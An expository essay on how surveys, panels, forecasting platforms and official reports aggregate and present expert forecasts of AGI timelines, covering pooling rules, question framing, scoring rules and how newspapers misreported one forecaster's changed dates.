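Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's points. A gamma curve starts at zero and climbs toward 100%, and two numbers, its *scale* and *shape*, determine its path. Raising the scale stretches the curve toward later dates, while raising the shape moves it later but narrows the spread of dates relative to their average. The researchers then averaged everyone's curves year by year, which is a linear pool, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

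Three invented respondents show how this works, and how much a different rule could change the result.

| | Shape | Scale | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 67% |
| Respondent 2 | 4 | 20 | 73 | 2% |
| Respondent 3 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 86% |
| Average of the curves | | | 19 | 52% |
| Median of each parameter | 4 | 10 | 37 | 14% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% after 19 years, while the middle respondent's own date is 17 years away. The two figures are close in this survey but could be further apart in another. Sarma and colleagues call 2047 a "median estimate", which is accurate for the averaged curve, but readers could easily mistake it for the middle researcher's answer.

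Fitting a curve can also produce a date that the respondent never considered. If someone gives chances of 9%, 16% and 30% within 10, 20 and 40 years, the fitted gamma curve reaches 50% after about 80 years, twice as far ahead as the last date in the question. That person may think there is an even chance that the event will never happen, but a gamma curve always approaches 100%.

Some respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for dates wrote "never" or "infinity" for one of the dates. Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100 million years and found that the exact figure made no difference. A linear pool can include such an answer because it only lowers the average probability that the event happens by a given year. An average of the dates would have been useless because these answers would have dominated it.

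### An early survey that averaged dates

Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and published both the medians and the means of the dates respondents gave. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, but few later surveys show so plainly how a handful of distant dates can make the mean much later than the median.

| Chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation |
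|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 59 years |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 153 years |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 396 years |

If one respondent had changed an answer of 2040 to 5000, the mean year for a 50% chance would have risen by about 18 years, but the median would probably not have moved. Very late answers also caused the large standard deviations, which therefore don't measure how far apart two typical respondents were.

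The median year for a 90% chance, 2075, also excludes the 28 of 170 respondents who said the chance would never get that high. If we count "never" as later than any year, the median for all 170 falls at about the 60th percentile of those who gave a year, so 2075 is probably too early.

Müller and Bostrom summarize the 50% date as "around 2040-2050", the survey's best-known range. The median for all respondents was 2040, and the medians for the four groups surveyed ran from 2040 to 2050, so the range seems to describe differences between groups, not between individuals.

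### What the narrow band measures

In Grace and colleagues' chart, the band around the averaged curve is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because the 2023 survey had about four times as many participants, which roughly halves the sampling error. They caution in the caption against concluding that researchers had moved closer together. As with the enlarged ski-resort panel, the band would narrow even if half of the respondents flatly disagreed with the other half.

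Another chart in the same paper uses a different kind of interval, which readers could easily misread if they interpret it like the first. For each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the chart shows the years in which the averaged curve reaches 25% and 75%. These intervals combine respondents' own uncertainty with their disagreement, and a larger sample wouldn't systematically narrow them.

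A sampling band also doesn't account for people who didn't answer. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts reached took part. Grace and colleagues looked for differences between participants and nonrespondents and found none large enough to change the results much, but they couldn't check whether nonrespondents had different timelines.

### Taking the median of the parameters

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 and fitted gamma curves in the same way. They then built a new curve from the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter, rather than averaging the curves. They chose this method because earlier research suggested that it was more accurate, and because outliers affect it less.

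They applied it to their own data and to the answers from AI Impacts' 2016 survey.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 answers, median parameters | 2032 | 2058 | 2106 |
| 2019 answers, median parameters | 2034 | 2060 | 2107 |

The averaged curve for the 2016 survey reaches 50% in 2061, so changing the pooling rule moved the date by about three years. For the 2019 answers, Zhang and colleagues found that the 50% dates were "remarkably close" under the two rules. These results are some evidence that the headline date does not depend heavily on the choice of rule.

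The rest of the curve is more sensitive to the pooling method. The median-parameter curve was steeper than the averaged curve, so it put less probability on very early and very late dates. This is probably because averaging keeps the disagreement between respondents as extra width, while a curve drawn from two medians is only as wide as one artificial respondent's forecast. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the steepness is partly due to gamma curves having to approach 100%, but that can't explain the difference between the two curves, since they built both from gamma curves.

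A comparison with AI Impacts' 2022 survey supports the same conclusion. Its averaged curve also reached 50% in 2060, but it reached 10% in 2029, five years before Zhang and colleagues' 2019 curve. The definitions and respondents differed, so the pooling rule may not account for all of the gap. But the choice of rule probably matters more at 10% than at 50%, and a government planning for early arrival would care about the 10% date.

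The artificial respondent's forecast can also differ from that of everyone in the survey. In the example with three people, the median shape comes from Respondent 2 and the median scale from Respondent 3. Combining them gives a forecast that reaches a 50% chance after 37 years, while the respondents' own forecasts reach it after 7, 17 and 73 years. Judging by the real surveys, this seems to be much less of a problem in large samples.

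### The same people, three years later

Zhang and colleagues also matched the 2016 and 2019 answers of 49 people who took both surveys. This group's pooled date moved from 2062 to 2076. The change wasn't statistically significant, and it looks less like a general change of mind once we separate the two question formats.

Among the 27 people who received fixed probabilities, the median time until a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, or from 2063 to 2059 when counted from the date of each survey. Among the 22 who received fixed periods, the median chance within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. The single date of 2076 does not show that the first group's forecast moved slightly earlier while the second group's moved later.

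For the 27 people with fixed probabilities, the mean time until a 50% chance fell from 453 years in 2016 to 125 years in 2019, while the median fell by seven years.

### How the wording changes the date

In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts assigned the two formats at random, so the difference between them can't reflect different kinds of researcher. The averaged curve reached 50% after 17 years (about 2040) with fixed probabilities and after 34 years (about 2057) with fixed periods. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave them equal weight. The headline estimate of 2047 therefore combines the two formats as well as the answers of 1,714 people.

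The 17-year gap between formats is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys that attracted much attention. But the change over time still looks real, because both surveys used both formats, and even the format that produced later dates gave an earlier date in 2023 than the combined result in 2022. The surveys are better evidence that researchers' expectations changed than of any particular arrival date.

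A different question produced a much larger gap. AI Impacts asked another set of respondents when it would be feasible to fully automate all *occupations*, again setting aside adoption. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2116, 69 years after the date for all *tasks*. This gap is hard to explain, because if machines can do every task more cheaply than people, it isn't obvious what would prevent them from doing every occupation.

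Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations for the different answers about tasks and occupations. The question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, while the one about occupations didn't. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking through those cases may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have considered adoption despite being told not to.

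The long-range dates don't move in step with the nearer ones either. Across 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the average 50% date moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. The 13-year shift in the long-range date suggests that it is based on something less exact than a count of the remaining tasks, although it is possible to become much more optimistic about the last steps while barely changing one's mind about the earlier ones.

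When AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and only 10% said "a lot". Yet Grace and colleagues describe a wide range of forecasts, which is visible in the individual curves on their chart. Some researchers may not realise how unusual their timelines are, which is another reason to publish the spread.

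### The latest AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. A Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the main results. Both dates moved closer again.

| Survey | 50% date for all tasks | 50% date for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
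| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Over eight years, the time experts expect it to take before machines can do every task has fallen from 45 years to 18. The gap between answers to the two questions has nearly halved since 2022, but it remains far larger than the change from one survey to the next.

The survey's answers were 21 months old when they were published. AI Impacts had invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses. About 10% responded, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. According to Portfolio, the survey's authors think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. Surveying more researchers from the same venues would reduce the sampling error but would not correct this underrepresentation.

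The survey also asked researchers for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. In 2023 the mean answer was 16.2% and the median 5%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. In 2024 the mean was 18.3% and the median 10%. The median doubled while the mean rose by only 2.1 percentage points, so the apparent change in opinion depends on which one is reported.

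Round numbers probably explain most of the difference. People tend to answer 5% or 10%, and seldom 7%. A median is robust to outliers but can jump when many answers fall on a few values. If 49% of respondents say 10% or more and the rest say 5% or less, the median is 5%. If two more people in every hundred switch to 10% or more, the median becomes 10%. In 2024, when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, which is close to the point where the median changes.

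A small poll by the news site Cybernews reported the spread of answers rather than a pooled date. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 researchers polled in October 2026 thought AGI already existed. Another 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% in three to five years, and 3.9% never. The median answer was therefore three to five years, which on its own would hide the fact that almost a quarter thought AGI already existed. The shares don't show how sure each respondent was. The sample is too small and informal to compare with AI Impacts' dates, and the poll used a definition of AGI that is easier to meet: a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

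### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to track uncertainty and disagreement separately. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's first three surveys, with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. On many questions, each expert gives a lower quartile, a median and an upper quartile, so the institute can measure how unsure that expert is.

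Across questions where experts could express uncertainty, 49% of the total variation came from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. If every expert were equally unsure, the pooled standard deviation would be about 1.4 times each expert's own. A report that gave only a typical expert's range would then leave out almost a third of the pooled range's width.

The figure is an average over many questions, so it doesn't show how much of the spread on any one question is disagreement. It also can't reveal an error that the experts share. When panelists forecast how much American work generative AI would assist by 2030, the survey showed them a past figure of 2% of work hours. The researchers who produced that 2% figure later revised it, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1%. If the low starting point pulled everyone's forecast down, neither half of the split would show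 that error.

That question also illustrates two meanings of "25th percentile" in the same report. The median expert predicted that AI would assist 18% of work hours. The typical expert's 25th percentile was 9%, which means that the typical expert saw a 75% chance of at least 9%. The report's charts instead plot the quartiles of the experts' medians, so a 25th percentile of 9% on a chart would mean that a quarter of the experts had a median of 9% or less. The caption includes a warning that the lines "are not confidence intervals", but this is easy to lose when someone copies the chart.

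Experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. Quoting only the median would hide the fact that these two groups disagree about whether this is likely.

A report can include the quartiles and still misstate what they mean. Sarma and colleagues write that one quarter of the experts gave a likelihood of 81% and another quarter gave 30%, but the quartiles mean that one quarter gave 81% or higher and another gave 30% or lower. They also shorten "solve or substantially assist" to "solve", which is a harder test.

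Some of LEAP's percentages are shares of experts, not probabilities. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of experts expected AI to "saturate" FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by 2030. They counted an expert toward that share if her median forecast was a score of at least 90%. If every expert had given saturation a 40% chance, none of their medians would have reached 90%, and the reported share would have been zero even though the pooled probability was 40%.

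Most of the disagreement on the panel is between people in the same profession. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar median forecasts, and the differences were rarely significant. A table with one row for each profession would therefore suggest far more agreement than exists.

### The corrected 23%

A second 23% figure in the same report caused more problems. Panelists read three descriptions of the world in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The original report stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. But the survey had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" as the best match in 2030.

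In a forum post about the error, a writer called titotal distinguishes three questions that are easy to confuse:

- What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
- What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
- What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

An expert's probability of rapid progress can differ a lot from the share of panelists she expects to choose "rapid", even if she reasons perfectly. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it by mistake or out of disagreement if it isn't. She should then expect about 34% of panelists to choose "rapid" (0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 20%).

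Working backward from an expected share of 23% gives a range of possible beliefs about rapid progress.

| Would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Would choose "rapid" if it isn't | Chance of rapid progress that fits an expected share of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |

The original wording was correct only if experts expected the panel to judge progress perfectly and unanimously. If they expected some disagreement among the panel in 2030, an expert could give the same answer while considering rapid progress quite unlikely.

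The right answer also depends on the scoring rule. An expert who expects the share to be either 80% or 20% should give the weighted average, 34% here, if the penalty is based on squared error, but 20%, the more likely of the two, if it is based on absolute error. titotal says that LEAP uses squared error, but doubts that many people worked this out while answering a question three and a half pages long. At least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong question.

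After the criticism, the institute changed the report to give 23% as the expected share of panelists, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the panel. This fixes the description but can't show which question each respondent had in mind, so the number remains hard to use.

The institute sensibly asked about the panel because anyone can count its votes and score the forecasts, even though people may still argue in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Karger also pointed out that none of the report's five main findings depended on this question. titotal accepts both points and proposes asking experts for their own probability as well as a forecast of the vote. This would take each expert a few more minutes and would separate their expectations about AI from their predictions of how their colleagues will vote.

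Another reader objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. An expert who expected less progress than that still had to choose one of the three scenarios, so a vote for "slow" could mean either that she expected that scenario or that she thought it was too optimistic.

### "AGI by 2050", if it comes before 2100

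The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarises the LEAP panel's spring 2026 forecasts about AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that could beat 90% of professionals at nearly all of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts gave a median probability of 80% that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system exists. On the assumption that this would happen, they gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

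The dates 2039 and 2065 most likely show a typical expert's own uncertainty, not how far apart the experts are. LEAP usually asks each panelist for quartiles and reports the median answer for each quartile, as it did for work hours, and the summary describes the dates as points where a probability reaches 25% and 75%. If the dates showed disagreement instead, a quarter of the experts would have a median before 2039 and another quarter would have one after 2065.

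The typical expert's middle range is 26 years wide, but this leaves out disagreement between experts. If that disagreement accounted for about half of the variation, as it does on the panel's average question, and the curves were normal, a pooled range that included it would be about 37 years wide. The actual figure could be quite different, because a question about AGI may not behave like the average question.

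The summary's heading gives the median forecast as "by 2050" without repeating the condition. Multiplying by the 80% shows how much the condition matters.

| By | Chance, assuming it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

These overall figures are approximate because the expert with the middle probability may not be the one with the middle date. Still, the typical expert seems to have thought there was less than a 50% chance that the panel would recognise AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, which is the date to compare with AI Impacts' date of 2042, although the two surveys define the event differently.

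Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts of how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their medians were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours of human work, respectively. Three days before the survey closed, with more than seven months of 2026 left, METR added a model to its benchmark that scored three hours and six minutes. The agreement among the three groups would have been a poor guide to how soon AI might reach that level.

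The spring survey also repeated a question from 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a full level.

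## AI timelines from named forecasters, platforms and official reports

The AI Futures Project, a small research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes a separate answer from each of its three forecasters, whereas a survey of 2,000 researchers has to pool their answers. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems automate their own development and eventually destroy humanity.

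### Each author's own forecast

The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all of its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Each publishes a full probability curve, so readers can distinguish each forecaster's uncertainty from the disagreement between them.

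In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines and added a third author, Brendan Halstead. With his inputs, the group's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Publishing both sets shows readers how much he adjusted the model's output using his own judgment.

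A simplified version of the model shows how the inputs affect the date. It starts from the coding speedup that AI gives engineers today, $u$, and assumes that $u - 1$ doubles every $d$ months. If an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of $U$, the wait is

$$\text{months} = d \times \log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median inputs are a speedup of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Changing only today's speedup gives quite different dates when counting from August 2026.

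| Speedup today | Basis for the figure | Months to go | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 | spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | spring 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff | 13 | autumn 2027 |

If two forecasters disagree about today's speedup, a better measurement could bring them closer. But differences over such inputs don't explain all of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's site, one author attributed much of the rest to "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents leads.

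The full model can also estimate the date from AI companies' revenue or from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Each author weights the three methods and mixes the results, which is in effect a linear pool of one person's forecasts. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave him similar dates. This is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent experts, since he chose the inputs for all three methods. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland saw the simplified model's results before setting his speedup inputs.

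Named forecasts also let readers follow a disagreement over time. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists both men's past medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group now defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
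| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 | 4 years |

(Lifland's 2021 figure was for "transformative AI", a related idea.)

An average of Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts would have fallen from about 2045 in 2021 to about 2030 in April 2025. Lifland's forecast moved by 29 years and Kokotajlo's by one, but readers who saw only the average could easily have concluded that both men had changed their minds. Lifland attributes part of a shift in mid-2024 to spending time around people with shorter timelines, so not all of his movement was a response to new evidence about AI.

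The August update also clarified what the authors were forecasting. Their supplementary materials had implied that they allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some authors had explicitly assumed there would be none. All of their forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who agrees with the authors about the technology but expects governments to slow AI down would therefore expect later dates.

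### What the Metaculus band means

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and forecast. About 1,900 people have answered its question about when someone will announce the first general AI system. In 2026, the community prediction was 8 November 2030, with a band from 26 March 2028 to October 2036.

Metaculus forecasters answer date questions by drawing a probability curve, which they can build from up to five overlapping humps. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median of the individual probabilities, with more weight on recent forecasts. For other questions, its help page describes a "weighted aggregate", apparently a linear pool that favours recent curves. However, the same page also describes the community prediction in general as a median.

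The central date is the pooled curve's median, and the band runs from the curve's lower quartile to its upper quartile, so the community gives a 25% chance of an announcement before late March 2028. People often misread the band as the spread of individual forecasts. When an earlier band began in 2027, JLW Newsletter's *AGI Timelines* took it to mean that one in four forecasters expected AGI by then. Longterm Wiki also describes the band as the quartiles of "individual predictions".

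A linear pool gives a 25% chance of AGI by March 2028 if every forecaster says 25%, but also if a quarter of them are certain it will arrive by then and the rest rule that out. A reader can't tell these cases apart without the individual forecasters' curves.

She also cannot tell why the band changes. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of July 2032 and a band 14 years wide. The 2026 band is eight and a half years wide. Forecasters may have become surer of their own dates, moved closer together or been replaced by other people. The help page gives an example of how much a change in membership can move the median. Three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the median drops to 50%, although nobody has changed their forecast.

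Metaculus accounts well for the possibility of a very late date or none at all, because forecasters can put probability on dates after 2199. In August 2025 the community put 1.4% there, which barely affects the median.

### Official reports without a date

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many colleagues, says AI progress up to 2030 could range from a plateau to rapid acceleration. It gives no pooled date.

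A reader can infer that its authors, as a group, don't consider either extreme absurd. She should hesitate to assume in her plans that progress will stall or that it will keep going. But she can't infer how likely either outcome is, or whether each author considers the whole range possible. Some may be confident of a plateau and others of acceleration, as with the two experts in Situation B.

Suppose a government can spend 10 million on preparations that would prevent a loss of 100 million if AI accelerated rapidly, but would otherwise be useless. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of rapid acceleration is above 10%. A panel could sign the report's wording if all its members put that chance at 5%, or if half put it at 1% and half at 40%. The average is 5% for the first panel and 20.5% for the second, so a government that weights the experts equally should spend the money only if it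 has the second panel.

Broad wording stays accurate longer than a specific number. Sarma and colleagues point out that the first edition, from January 2025, needed two updates that autumn because AI was advancing too fast for a yearly report. Broad wording may also help people who disagree to sign the same document, which could give it more authority than any one signer has.

Sarma and colleagues' review for RAND gives no timeline either, because they think one would be misleadingly precise. They advise governments to prepare for AGI outcomes that are plausible and serious even if they seem unlikely, as governments already do when planning for a war over Taiwan. They also recommend choosing in advance which developments should lead a government to reconsider its assumptions, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

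This approach lets a government act without settling on a date. But a government can't prepare fully for every plausible disaster, so it still needs some idea of how likely each one is when it divides up the budget.

Sarma and colleagues explain the disagreement behind the range more fully than the international report does. They trace it to differing views on whether scaling up current methods will be enough, how quickly AI's abilities will grow and how quickly the economy will change in response. They want forecasters to establish whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. New data might lead experts who differ about facts to change their forecasts, but it will not settle a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable.

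### Keeping groups of experts apart

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares five groups by the year in which each group's forecast reaches a 25% chance of AGI. This is a middle course between giving a single pooled date and listing individual forecasts.

| Group | When they forecast | 25% chance of AGI by |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | 2026 |
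| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 |
| Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters | 2023 | about 2029 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | about 2032 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | 2047 |

The median of these dates is 2029 and the mean is 2032, but neither would help a reader who trusts some groups more than others. The review lists reasons for and against trusting each group. Company leaders, for instance, see unreleased systems before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, but they also raise money by being optimistic. A reader can use these reasons to choose her own weights, whereas a pooled date has the weights built in. She still can't see the disagreement within each group, which is large among the researchers. Some of them expect AGI within a few years and others in centuries.

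The groups also look further apart in the table than they would if they had all forecast on the same day. The tournament's superforecasters answered before ChatGPT was released, and Samotsvety's date moved considerably earlier between 2022 and 2023. Metaculus's date for a 25% chance moved later, from 2027 in the table to 2029 by February 2026.

The review concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, although many experts expect it much later. It compares this to boarding a plane that 30% of experts say will explode. Few people would board, partly because missing a flight does so little harm. The analogy therefore supports precautions that require small sacrifices better than those that require large ones. It also treats the share of experts who predict an outcome as roughly the probability of that outcome.

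### The forecasts side by side

| Source | Event | Condition | Central figure | Range | What the range measures | Can a reader recover the conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Unclear until August, when the authors assumed the fastest feasible progress | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | A full curve for each author | That author's uncertainty | Yes |
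| Metaculus, 2026 | Announcement of a system that passes four tests | None | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | Middle half of a pooled curve | No |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | AI progress up to 2030 | None | None | Plateau to rapid acceleration | Outcomes the authors consider possible | No |
| Sarma and colleagues, 2026 | AGI, under several definitions | Current trends in investment and progress broadly continue | None of their own | 2030s to 2047 | Differences between forecasting methods | Partly, through the reasons for it |
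| 80,000 Hours | AGI, with definitions that vary | None | None; it compares 25% dates | 2026 to 2047 | Differences between groups | Between groups only |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task | No major disruption to science | 2047 | Narrow band around the average curve | Sampling error | Partly, from a chart of individual curves |
| LEAP panel, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 | Probably a typical expert's uncertainty | No |

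Averaging the central figures in this table would be misleading because they refer to different events. Metaculus requires a single system to pass a difficult Turing test, score well on tests of general knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car. 80,000 Hours considers these criteria too strict, because robotics lags behind other AI, and also too lenient, because a system could meet them without being able to do most remote jobs. Two people with the same expectations for software could give very different dates because they disagree about how soon a robot will be able to assemble the car.

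Forecast dates can differ by years depending on how the milestone is defined. In the same 2026 figures, the site's median for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone, was September 2027, more than three years before the date for general AI.

Differing definitions can also make forecasts seem closer than they are. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030, a month after the 2026 Metaculus date, but his definition covers virtually all cognitive tasks and has no robotics test. Comparing his AGI date with Lifland's date for an automated coder, then early 2032, would make the two men seem about a year apart, when their AGI dates were four years apart.

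The sources in the table aren't independent either. Kokotajlo and Lifland have both forecast on Metaculus, and Lifland helped lead Samotsvety. Sarma and colleagues find the general move toward earlier dates more convincing because it appears across independent methods. This is partly right, but the same people and news influence several of those methods, so a reader who treats them as fully independent will be too confident.

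### How a forecast reached the headlines

The AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of 2025, and newspapers soon reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the *Irish Examiner* ran a nearly identical one, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), in the business magazine *Inc*, claimed that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) gave the new date as 2030.

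According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers had compared two different statistics. The old date of 2027 was a mode, the single most likely year. The new date was the model's output when every input was set to its median. A mode can be much earlier than a median. If a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 10% to 2030 and the remaining 44% to later years, her mode is 2027 and her median is 2030. A journalist who saw her mode one year and her median the next would report a three-year delay, although the forecaster hadn't changed her mind.

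The newspapers also mixed up the authors. When the articles appeared, the project's website still used Lifland's inputs by default, and several papers presented the result as Kokotajlo's view, which is probably where the 2034 came from. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, but the papers reported a shift of seven years. The group accepts part of the blame for not displaying its old medians or its new mode prominently.

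The headlines mentioned only Kokotajlo, the direction of the change and the destruction of humanity. They left out Lifland, the probability curves and the difference between automated coding, AGI and superintelligence. The destruction of humanity got the most attention, but it wasn't based on any forecast. Even the *Inc* article noted that Kokotajlo didn't know if or when AI would destroy humanity.

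Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again in their next update, and one headline handled their disagreement better. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reported the change instead of a date. The two forecasters were still two years apart, but both had moved by roughly 18 months, so the headline was accurate for both. The article itself called Kokotajlo's date "their median prediction", though it also gave Lifland's.

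### One figure or a range

The practical case for a single figure is that people can put it into a budget, compare it with last year's and check it against the outcome. Metaculus, for example, once published a second forecast that used a more sophisticated model to weight people by skill. Because both this forecast and the ordinary community prediction were numerical, their accuracy could be compared. On questions that resolved in 2021, the second forecast was only slightly more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.107 compared with 0.108. Metaculus retired it in 2024.

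A scoring rule has to reward honest forecasts. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Someone who believes 80% would score 0.68 on average by reporting 80% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but 0.8 by reporting 100%. A *proper* scoring rule, such as one based on squared error, removes the incentive to exaggerate.

A forecast that gives a date without a probability is also hard to score. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that some of the company's statements suggest a probability above 50% and others don't. If no such system exists by then, that would be strong evidence against a 90% forecast but very weak evidence against a 20% one.

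Detailed scenarios have some of the same advantages as single figures. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific scenario is useful even if it is unlikely. His group has since compared real progress with *AI 2027* and estimates that it is moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 instead of at the start of the year. The comparison also showed errors, such as the prediction that China would have consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026.

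The case for reporting a range is that a single date looks far more precise than the forecaster's knowledge. Metaculus gives its central estimate to the day, although the band around it is more than eight years wide. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, then about a year and a half earlier by April 2026. Anyone who planned around one of those dates would have had to redo their plans within months.

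A range with a stated probability can get a bad score for being too wide, so critics' complaint that a wide enough range can't be wrong applies only to ranges with no stated probability. A standard rule for a 50% range adds its width in years to four times the number of years by which it misses, and lower scores are better. If AGI arrives in 2040, a range from 2028 to 2036 scores 8 + 4 × 4 = 24, while a range from 2026 to 2100 contains the right year but scores 74.

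No scoring rule works for "anything from a plateau to rapid acceleration", because it will be correct whatever happens by 2030. Halstead's 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 will have a squared error of 0.16 if it has arrived by then and 0.36 if it hasn't. But his forecast assumes that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, so if governments or companies slow it down, his forecast may also be impossible to score.
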